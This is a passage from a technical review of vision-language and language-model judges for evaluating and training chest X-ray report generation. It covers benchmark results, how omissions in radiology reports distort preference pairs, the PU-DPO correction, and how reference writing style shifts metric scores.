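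Khanbayov and Kurban ran a related test with newer judges on charts, visual illusions, maths figures and science questions. They measured how often a judge scored correct reasoning higher than the same reasoning with one false visual claim, counting ties as misses. They also edited the image to make the false claim true and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they only re-saved the image.

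| Judge | Detects the false claim | Verdict follows the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| VisualPRM-8B (trained to check reasoning steps) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.48 | −0.01 |

The second column can make a judge look worse than it is. If an edit is too subtle for the judge to notice, the verdict stays the same, as it would if the judge had never looked at the image. On the 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim but still scored 0 on the edited images. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting the detection rate too, since it describes how the judge performs on unedited images.

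Neither column in the table predicts how well a judge selects answers. When the judges picked the best of several candidate answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong one only 11% of the time, the lowest rate among the judges compared, despite its poor scores in the table. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. Building preference pairs also involves selecting among candidates, so a developer would do better to test a judge on selection directly.

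### The same events in a different format

A reliable judge should also give the same verdict when only the presentation of the evidence changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested this in a simple grid world, where a simulated agent must complete tasks such as opening doors in the right order. The judge is given pictures of the run and classifies it as a success or failure. The simulator provides the true outcome, so the labels are not in dispute.

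GPT-4o recognised 28% of successful runs when the frames were combined into one storyboard, but 78% when they were separate images. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 72% and 67%. GPT-5.4 recognised only 6% in both formats because it called almost every run a failure. The prompts for the two formats differed somewhat, so the layout may not account for the whole effect.

In a larger test, the judges saw 432 pairs of runs. Each pair had a success and a matching failure, with one change to the world causing the different outcome. GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9%. Guessing at random on each run would get both right in 25% of pairs. In a separate comparison on 98 pairs, the judge again did much better when it didn't have to extract the facts from an image. GPT-5.4 got 47% of pairs right from the pictures and 77% from a written record of the simulator's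 state.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models as annotators, with and without an image beside the text. It reports that irrelevant images made the models' labels less stable and added no useful information.

### Judging medical images

In medicine, the judge also needs specialist knowledge. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Med-RewardBench*, which tests judges on 1,026 medical image cases from 13 parts of the body and 8 clinical departments. They kept questions that at most two of five small models could answer, had 12 larger models write answers, and drew two answers at random for each question. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Then 32 models judged the same pairs. The table shows how often some of them agreed with the doctors;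 guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | General, commercial | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General, open | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General, commercial | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General, commercial | 60.3% |
| MedDr (40B) | Medical | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | Medical | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | Medical | 54.8% |
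| Med-Flamingo (9B) | Medical | 51.3% |

The medical models did barely better than chance, so training a model to answer medical questions evidently doesn't make it a good judge of other models' answers. GPT-4o's overall score was 52.1%, but its scores for the 13 parts of the body average about 56%, so one of these figures may be wrong. GPT-4o would rank near the bottom of the 32 models with a score of 52.1% and around the middle with 56%.

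Radiology scores ranged from 46.2% to o1's 65.6%, while the best score in gastroenterology was 76.0%. No judge reached 70% on images of the eye. On accuracy, the dimension that matters most for X-ray reports, most judges agreed with the doctors only about 55% of the time.

All these models are now old, and the doctors were generalists with four or five years of experience, not radiologists. More recent tests use newer models but look at narrower tasks. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most are about whether a particular finding is present, and 696 are about whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. A claim-checking judge like the one Yu and colleagues built for photographs would have to answer these kinds of questions.

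Gemma-4-26B did best, with 68.8% correct, followed by Qwen3-VL-32B with 65.0%. A medical language model that received the question but no X-ray got 55.3%, which was higher than the scores of two systems that received the image. One of them, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to every question. In a balanced sample of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The labels came from existing reports, which may explain some of the radiologists' apparent errors.

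Lotfinia and colleagues then swapped each X-ray for one from another patient for whom the answer was the opposite. A system that relied on the image should have changed nearly all its correct answers. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of them and Qwen3-VL-32B 48%. Gemma did respond to the image, since it usually refused to answer when the X-ray was replaced with a photograph of a cat, often on the grounds that there was no chest. But it was much less reliable at telling one patient's X-ray from another's. A simple classifier trained on image features, without a language model, did better than any of the vision-language models at deciding whether a finding was present.

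Models have particular trouble judging their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh conversation. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal and three medical ones, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. For five of them, this rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

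All six judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. This problem could also affect methods in which the model in training judges its own drafts. If the model misses the same effusion when it writes and when it judges, adding self-labelled data won't correct the mistake.

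The strongest models have trouble with medical images too. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 difficult cases from real patients to seven frontier systems, and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The systems tended to stop reading an image at the first finding, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The study tested how well they answered questions rather than how well they judged, but a judge that also stopped at the first finding would be poor at noticing what a report leaves out.

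A lack of medical knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), language models graded written clinical answers against a rubric, with no images. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time on one task and 91% on another, while physicians agreed with each other 77% and 88% of the time. Agreement was lower on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 reached only about 30%.

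### Can training make a better judge?

Park and colleagues trained judges to handle perceptual errors using only about 3,000 examples. Each example has a correct answer, a copy with a false visual detail, and a copy with both a false detail and bad reasoning. The judge earns the full reward for ranking them in that order, less for a partly correct order, and nothing for the reverse. Training reduced Flex-Judge's errors on pairs with an altered visual detail from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors in which the judge had seen the detail correctly but ignored it fell from 14.1% to 7.6%.

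The benefit was smaller on ordinary answers. Excluding ties, agreement with people's choices rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B. GPT-4o scored 73.6% on the same pairs. Planted errors are easy to produce in bulk, but they cover only some of the ways real answers differ.

Chen and colleagues focused on judges being misled by length. They generated short and long chains of reasoning, both correct and incorrect, and paired them so that length didn't indicate which answer was better. With about 13,000 of these pairs and a larger set of public ones, they raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on M-JudgeBench from 50.8% to 62.4%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.8%. Its accuracy on the part of the test about length rose from 24.7% to 44.5%, still below chance.

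The results on other collections were mixed. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 63.9% to 80.8%, but training on the public pairs alone brought it to 77.2%. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench didn't improve. A large gain on one collection of pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge has improved in general. Ding and colleagues saw a modest gain in medicine, where fine-tuning on 10,000 questions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement with the doctors from 52.2% to 57.5%.

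Other methods change the order of the judge's steps. *MJ1* (2026) trains a judge to describe the images first, then list the claims in each answer and check them against its description, so that the image influences the verdict before the answers can. Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, MirageCheck, that needs no training. Suppose a model has accepted its own answer that an effusion is on the left. It solves the problem again without seeing that answer, and this time answers "right". The disagreement becomes a neutral question, such as "On which side is the fluid?", and a fresh copy of the model answers it from the image without seeing either earlier answer. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it. MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. It can't help when the model makes the same mistake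 each time it examines the image.

### Where a good judge is still missing

Good vision-language judges now exist for everyday photographs and charts. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected most of the planted visual errors, and even the much weaker judges of 2024 produced pairs that reduced invented content in image descriptions. These judges are still less accurate than people. Khanbayov and Kurban cite results from Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer and broader test, on which the strongest model scored 75 to 80% and humans more than 90%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, the newest commercial judges in these experiments, are no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may well do better.

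For medical images, the premise still holds for off-the-shelf models. The open models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested did much worse than radiologists on single findings in chest X-rays, and judging a whole report requires many such decisions. Developers who want a reference-free judge for medical images need to build a specialised one, as *RadRef* attempts to do.

Training a language model to check reports can make it far more accurate at the task. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) introduces Rad-Linter, a language model trained to check chest X-ray reports against evidence from the image. On reports from patients who were not in its training data, it was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a set of fixed rules and 50.8% for a language model without the training. An automatic labeller supplied the correct answers for this test, so the 93.4% measures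 agreement with that labeller, not with radiologists.

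## What happens when the expert's report leaves out something visible?

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, and they often leave out findings irrelevant to it. If a doctor in intensive care orders an X-ray to check where a breathing tube ends, the report may describe the tube and not mention that the heart is mildly enlarged. This omission doesn't hurt the doctor, but a judge that uses the report as its reference will treat the enlarged heart as made up when a draft mentions it.

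### Why reports have gaps

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert with their reports. Five radiologists decided by majority vote which conditions each image showed, and another radiologist, who did not see the images, noted which conditions the original reports mentioned. In 101 cases the image showed an enlarged heart and the report did not mention one, while the reverse happened 15 times. For atelectasis, which is partly collapsed lung tissue, the counts were 75 and 31. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and that their reports don't consistently mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. Similarly, in patients with tubes and other devices, radiologists would rather comment on more pressing changes than on atelectasis.

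Some gaps were unintentional. One report left out an effusion that its writer had overlooked. Other conditions seemed to be missing because they were in the findings section, and the radiologist who read the reports saw only the impression.

Reports can also cover a finding without naming it. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 X-rays alongside their reports and found effusions, atelectasis, enlarged hearts and medical devices that the reports didn't spell out. The reports described many of the lung findings only as "stable findings". That is enough for a doctor who has the previous report, but a text-only judge can't match that phrase with a draft that describes an effusion.

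Few of these gaps seem to endanger patients. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist who reviewed them found only 47 examinations with a clinically relevant finding that the report had left out. The other flags were mistakes by the software or concerned details that didn't matter. But even a harmless omission can do damage in training. The enlarged heart may be irrelevant to this patient's doctor, but a model that learns not to mention it will also leave it out for the next patient, whose doctor may not know about it. GREEN is supposed to ignore insignificant errors, but it can't determine whether a patient's doctors already know about a finding.

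### How often reports leave findings out

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues call this problem omission noise. To measure it, they had two radiologists look at X-rays from CheXpert and compared their answers with the findings and impression sections of the original reports. A finding counted as present if either radiologist marked it "definitely present" or "probably present".

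| Finding | X-rays on which a radiologist saw it | Missing from the report | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 16 | 11.3% |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 21 | 38.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |

The reports missed almost half of the enlarged hearts, but when a report didn't mention one, it was usually right. Of the 195 reports that didn't mention an enlarged heart, only 14 (7.2%) belonged to a patient who seemed to have one. The figure was 9.9% for atelectasis and 19.8% for effusion.

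The omission rates are rough. With 14 cases out of 32, the true rate for enlarged hearts could plausibly be from 28% to 61%. The either-reader rule also makes omissions look more common, since a hesitant "probably" from one reader is enough. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, agreement between individual readers on enlarged hearts was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, mainly because they differed on how big a heart must be to count as enlarged. Some of the 14 omissions may therefore be hearts that the original radiologist considered normal.

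A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem, though. For the 500 X-rays labeled by majority vote of five radiologists, the original reports didn't mention 102 of 151 enlarged hearts (68%), 80 of 153 cases of atelectasis (52%) and 20 of 104 effusions (19%). These rates are probably too high for a different reason, which is that the labels for the original reports seem to cover only the impression section.

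### How an omission reverses a pair

Suppose an X-ray shows a breathing tube (A), a left-sided effusion (B), atelectasis (C) and an enlarged heart (D). The radiologist's report lists A, B and C. The model writes two drafts. Draft 1 mentions A, B and D, and draft 2 mentions only A and B. The table applies GREEN's formula, matches / (matches + significant errors), and treats every error as significant.

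| | Against the report (A, B, C) | Against the image (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1: A, B, D | 2 matches, C missing, D "invented": 2/4 = 0.50 | 3 matches, C missing: 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Draft 2: A, B | 2 matches, C missing: 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2 matches, C and D missing: 2/4 = 0.50 |

Draft 1 describes the patient better, but draft 2 becomes the chosen answer. The drafts differ only in draft 1's statement that the heart is enlarged, so the main effect of DPO's training step is to make the model less likely to produce that correct statement.

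An omission in the report doesn't always reverse the pair, even when only one draft mentions the missing finding. If draft 1 had also mentioned the atelectasis, it would have scored 3/4 = 0.75 against the report and won despite the penalty. A reversal is most likely when the drafts are otherwise about equally good.

### Why the errors don't average out

Judges make random mistakes too, and training copes with those fairly well. Suppose that, going by the image, a finding is present with probability $p$. A judge who knew the truth would favour the draft that mentions it with that probability. If the judge's verdict is flipped at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the probability becomes

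$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the flips weaken the signal without reversing it. *Provably Robust DPO (2024)* corrects the loss for flips of this kind so that it equals the noise-free loss on average.

If reports mention a fraction $c$ of the findings that are present and never invent any, a judge that relies on the report will favour mentioning a finding with probability $p\,c$, where $p$ is the probability, given the image, that the finding is present. This exceeds one half only when $p > 1/(2c)$. With the two radiologists' figure for enlarged hearts, $c$ is about 0.56, so training favours mentioning an enlarged heart only when the image makes it at least 89% likely. More data won't help, because every omission pushes training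 away from mentioning the finding. If reports left out more than half of all enlarged hearts, training would favour not mentioning one even when the image showed it clearly.

Models trained on reports tend to leave out findings. In *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation (2025)*, one such model missed findings in 13.6% of cases and invented them in 6.7%, and its reports contained about one fewer abnormality than the radiologists'. Omissions in the training reports may not be the main cause, because the model received one view of the chest at a time and some findings in the reports were visible only in another view.

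Reference reports can also mention findings that are not visible in the image. In 65 cases in the comparison by Jain and colleagues, the report mentioned an effusion that the five radiologists did not see, while only 11 effusions were missing from the reports. The original radiologists had earlier X-rays, so they could write about a "trace residual" effusion that nobody would call from the new image alone. The term "omission noise" therefore fits enlarged hearts well but effusions poorly, at least in that collection.

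### What should silence count as?

The simplest policy is to treat every unmentioned finding as absent, as is usual for labels taken from chest X-ray reports. Ignoring unmentioned findings would be safer but would discard most of the negative examples. In *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection*, between 82% and 100% of the "not present" labels for the main findings came from reports that did not mention the finding.

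Language-model judges also differ in how they treat findings that a reference doesn't mention. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, gave eight judges a checklist of findings from an X-ray and one sentence from a report, without the image, and asked whether the checklist supported the sentence. Some sentences correctly denied a finding that the checklist didn't mention, such as "no pleural effusion" when there was no entry for effusions. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these sentences and Phi-4-mini accepted 97%. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore change how unmentioned findings are treated without noticing.

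One compromise is to treat a finding's omission from the report as weak evidence that it is absent. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, trained a model to detect findings in CT scans and gave each unmentioned finding a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a finding that the report explicitly denied. How unmentioned findings are treated also affects evaluation. They scored the model on abdominal scans by the chance, in per cent, that it ranks a scan with a finding above one without it. The score was 92.3 when they skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9 when they counted them as absent.

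A fixed weight reduces the training pressure to leave out a finding by the same amount for every finding, however often reports omit it. *EviDent-CBCT (2026)*, which compares similar policies for dental scans, notes that it's impossible to tell from reports alone whether a finding was absent, overlooked or habitually left out. To improve on a fixed weight, a developer needs an estimate of how often each finding is present but unreported.

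### PU-DPO: pairs that differ in one finding

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a remedy, PU-DPO, that uses such an estimate. It is named after positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from some known positive examples and many unlabelled ones. Here the positives are X-rays whose reports mention the finding, and all other X-rays are unlabelled.

The method builds each pair by editing a single draft rather than ranking drafts by an overall score. The model writes a draft for each X-ray, and a language model that never sees the image edits it. The editor first makes the draft agree with the radiologist's report on one finding, such as an enlarged heart. It then produces a version $a^+$ that mentions the finding and a version $a^-$ that omits it, leaving the other sentences unchanged. The method discards a pair if either version's length differs from the original draft's by more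 than half.

A radiologist checked 70 of these pairs, rated 69 of them, and considered 67 usable. The results were weakest in the group where the original report had mentioned the finding. Only 14 of the 20 chosen answers in that group were clearly correct. The other six fell short mostly because they took too much certainty from the report.

Since $a^-$ contains neither "the heart is enlarged" nor "the heart is normal", the pairs teach the model when to mention a finding but don't directly teach it to avoid false denials. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, consider a false denial more dangerous than leaving the finding out, because it can delay a diagnosis. They point out that GREEN penalizes a false denial no more than an omission. Three earlier models they checked on chest CT scans made between 33 and 64 false denials per 100 reports.

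### The corrected loss

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model in training prefers $a^+$ to $a^-$ for the image $x$, which is the $\sigma(\cdots)$ in the DPO loss. If the finding is present, the loss for the pair should be $L^+ = -\log q(x)$, which is small when the model prefers to mention it. If the finding is absent, it should be $L^- = -\log(1 - q(x))$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all X-rays that really show the finding. With perfect labels, the average loss would be

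$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[L^+] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{absent}}[L^-]$$

The second average is the problem, since nobody has a list of X-rays on which the finding is definitely absent. But the full collection is a mixture of the two groups, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[L^-] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[L^-] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{absent}}[L^-]$$

Solving this for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives the PU-DPO loss:

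$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[L^+] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[L^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[L^-]$$

The first term rewards the model for mentioning the finding where it is present. The second penalizes mentioning it on any X-ray, including those that show it. The third cancels that penalty for X-rays that show the finding, whether or not the report mentioned it.

PU-DPO still needs examples to estimate the averages over "present" X-rays, so it uses the X-rays whose reports mention the finding. It assumes that these are a random sample of all the X-rays that show the finding, which means that whether a radiologist mentions an effusion must not depend on what the effusion looks like.

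Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the correction with a batch of 64 X-rays and $\alpha = 0.6$. The finding is present on 38.4 of them on average, and the reports mention it on 32, so they leave it out in 6.4 cases. Suppose the model has $q = 0.9$ where the finding is present and 0.2 where it is absent. The table shows how strongly each group of X-rays pushes the model in one training step, with positive numbers for a push towards mentioning the finding and negative numbers for a push towards leaving it out. The table also has a column for ordinary DPO, which weights every pair equally and treats the finding as absent whenever the report doesn't mention it.

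| Group | Perfect labels | Ordinary DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and mentioned (32) | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Present but not mentioned (6.4) | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Total for X-rays with the finding | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Absent (25.6) | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Ordinary DPO can learn the reverse preference even when there are only a fifth as many hidden cases as mentioned ones, because it gives more weight to pairs that contradict the model's current preference. PU-DPO can't identify which X-rays are hidden cases, so it still pushes the model the wrong way on them, but it compensates by pushing harder the right way on the mentioned cases.

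In a small batch, the second term minus the third can be negative, even though it estimates a loss that is never negative. When that happens, PU-DPO sets the difference to zero, an idea from *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator (2017)*.

Radiologists probably omit mild findings more often than severe ones, so a single $\alpha$ for all effusions would be too crude. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore apply the loss separately to seven narrower findings: small effusions on the left, right or both sides, mild atelectasis in the same three locations, and a mildly enlarged heart. Each training batch covers only one finding.

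### Erasing findings on purpose

The first test used X-rays whose reports explicitly confirmed or denied a finding, with equal numbers of each. Kobayashi and colleagues erased the finding from a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports and trained MedGemma, an open medical model, on the resulting data. They gave PU-DPO the true $\alpha$ of 0.5. They also tested Dr-DPO, a method for noisy preferences that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the theory that those pairs are mislabelled. The table shows sensitivity, the share of true findings that the trained model reported, on 5,000 test images per finding.

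| Finding and method | Nothing erased | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion: DPO | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Effusion: Dr-DPO | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Effusion: PU-DPO | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart: DPO | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Enlarged heart: Dr-DPO | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart: PU-DPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO's sensitivity for effusions stayed at about 0.76 however many mentions were erased. Its specificity, the share of X-rays without an effusion on which the model correctly reported none, stayed at 0.94 or 0.95. With 30% of mentions erased, PU-DPO found 10 percentage points more of the enlarged hearts than ordinary DPO, but its specificity for them was 0.87 instead of 0.91. The paper describes a steady decline for ordinary DPO, although its sensitivity for effusions recovered at the highest erasure rate.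 Dr-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, and for effusions it did much worse at 30%. A model that has learned to omit findings has a low loss on the mislabelled pairs, so Dr-DPO does not down-weight them.

This was a favourable test for PU-DPO, because the omissions were random by design and the method knew exactly how common the finding was.

### Real omissions

The second test used the reports as radiologists had written them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained three models on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert and tested them on X-rays whose reports explicitly confirmed or denied the finding, so omissions didn't affect the scores. The table gives sensitivity and specificity on MIMIC-CXR for effusion, atelectasis and enlarged heart combined. "DPO" uses the same edited pairs as PU-DPO but without the correction.

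| Model | Original | After imitating reports | DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| MedGemma | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| NV-Reason | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.82 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the reports made every model report these findings less often, and the drop was severe for two of them. Training on the edited pairs avoided this drop even without the correction. Adding the correction raised sensitivity by 5 percentage points for LLaVA-Rad and by about 1 for the other two. Part of LLaVA-Rad's gain came from reporting more findings overall, since its specificity fell. On CheXpert, the correction again raised sensitivity, by 1 to 2 points over DPO, but NV-Reason's sensitivity was no higher than the original model's. Scores for all 14 CheXbert labels stayed close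 to those of the original models or improved.

These tests can't show whether the models report findings that radiologists leave out, so Kobayashi and colleagues counted how many of these hidden findings each model reported on the 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. PU-DPO recovered noticeably more hidden atelectasis than DPO did, but no more of the hidden enlarged hearts, which were the most common omission.

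This is probably because radiologists don't omit enlarged hearts at random. A statistical test found that image features differed between X-rays with reported and unreported enlarged hearts (p = 0.016), but found no difference for atelectasis or effusion. If radiologists mainly mention the most obvious cases, the correction emphasizes those cases more, and the model learns little about subtle ones. The effusion result is weak evidence, because a test with only 20 hidden effusions could easily miss a difference.

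Kobayashi and colleagues say the set is too small to establish that the improvements are consistent. They trained each model once per setting, used only frontal views and covered three findings. Whether omissions are random may also depend on the ward, since a finding worth reporting in an emergency department may not be worth reporting in intensive care.

### Estimating what is hidden

Outside a simulation, $\alpha$ is unknown. A developer can't choose it by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data (2019)* explains that this approach fails for this family of methods because a model that labels every example positive has zero loss when $\alpha = 1$.

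Kobayashi and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell X-rays whose reports mention a finding from X-rays whose reports don't. Suppose 20% of the mentioned cases and 2% of the unmentioned ones score above some high threshold. If no X-ray without the finding scores that high, all of that 2% are hidden cases, where the finding is present but the report omits it. Hidden cases should pass the threshold as often as mentioned ones, so they must make up 2/20, or 10%, of the unmentioned group. By this method, each of the seven findings is present in between 9% and 17% of the CheXpert X-rays whose reports don't mention it. The calculation again assumes that hidden and mentioned cases look alike, so it is least reliable for enlarged hearts.

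A wrong estimate of $\alpha$ shifts the balance between missed and invented findings. In the simulation with 20% of effusions erased, the true $\alpha$ of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 0.76. Setting it to 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. Setting it to 0.4 gave a sensitivity of 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO. The results match because the reports mentioned an effusion on 40% of the X-rays, and setting $\alpha$ to the reported share means assuming that nothing is hidden, which reduces the method's loss to the ordinary DPO loss.

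The paper gives conflicting advice on whether to guess high or low. Its appendix recommends guessing slightly high, based on this simulation, while the main text calls a low guess the safe strategy for real reports. Guessing low gives up some of the benefit and guessing high risks more false alarms, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm in the clinic. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that radiologists could estimate the prevalence of each finding directly, which would take them far less time than judging pairs.

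## Does a reference-based judge reward the facts or the way the report is written?

A reference that leaves nothing out can still mislead a judge. Two radiologists can agree on every finding in an X-ray and write quite different reports, and a draft may score higher against one of them simply because its style is closer. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, worked with a radiologist to sort these differences into four dimensions:

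| Dimension | One radiologist writes | Another writes |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | "LUNGS: Well expanded and clear." | "The lungs are well expanded and clear." |
| Completeness | "Lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." | "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." |
| Granularity | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55." | "Mild cardiomegaly." |
| Language | "Opacity consistent with atelectasis." | "Opacity likely represents atelectasis." |

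Organization includes where a statement goes. Some radiologists put a possible diagnosis in the findings section, and others put it only in the impression. If the judge reads only the findings, a diagnosis given only in the impression looks like an omission.

### Rewriting the reference without changing the facts

To measure how much style matters, Jeong and colleagues rewrote reference reports in 12 ways, each changing one aspect of style. One copy of OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the report, and another checked that the new version had the intended style and the same clinical meaning. If the check failed, the first copy tried again, up to five times. Some changes are impossible for some reports. For example, a report that only says "mild cardiomegaly" can't gain a measurement unless the model makes one up.

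Thirteen radiologists then checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found minor discrepancies that shouldn't affect treatment in another 9.4%, so 98.8% of pairs kept their clinical meaning. The other six pairs had major discrepancies. In 92.7% of pairs, the rewritten report looked at least as realistic as the original.

Nine models wrote findings sections for 13,533 X-ray studies from four collections, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. Jeong and colleagues scored each model's text against the original references and then against the rewritten ones. The model's text stayed the same, so any change in its score came from the reference.

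### How far the scores moved

For each kind of rewriting, they calculated the change in each model's average score on each collection, which gives 36 changes. The table shows the spread of the middle half of these changes, measured in standard deviations of the metric's original scores across models and collections. If a rewriting moved every score by the same amount, the spread would be 0 and the models would keep their order.

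| Metric | Average spread over all rewritings | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

The two steadiest metrics are language-model judges. CRIMSON ignores normal findings by design, so whether a reference lists or summarizes them has little effect on its score. The other three metrics rely at least partly on medical terms extracted from the two reports.

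Ostmeier and colleagues' prompt for GREEN tells the judge to concentrate on clinical findings rather than writing style, but the wording of the reference can still affect the score. In one case, CheXagent missed a granuloma (a small nodule, usually left by an old infection) but correctly described the pleura, the lining around the lungs, as otherwise normal. Its report scored 0.833, which is what five matches and one significant error would give. When the reference condensed its normal findings into a more general statement, GREEN no longer found a match and the score fell to 0.

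Such shifts can change which model looks best. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, RadCliQ ranked the model Libra first and CheXOne third. With references that condensed the normal findings, CheXOne came first and Libra second. Libra was significantly better than CheXOne with the original references, but across the 12 kinds of rewriting it was significantly better in only two, significantly worse in six and tied in four.

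The cause is often a match in vocabulary. One kind of rewriting merges statements about the heart and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) into one about the "cardiomediastinal silhouette". On one collection, this rewriting improved MedVersa's RadCliQ score by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma's by 0.13. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on that collection, while MedGemma uses it in 0.7%.

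Most comparisons between models held, however. For the typical rewriting, 7.6% reversed with a change in statistical significance under RadGraph-F1, and 7.0% did under RadCliQ. Such reversals were rare with CRIMSON and CheXbert F1. Combining several style changes generally changed the rankings more.

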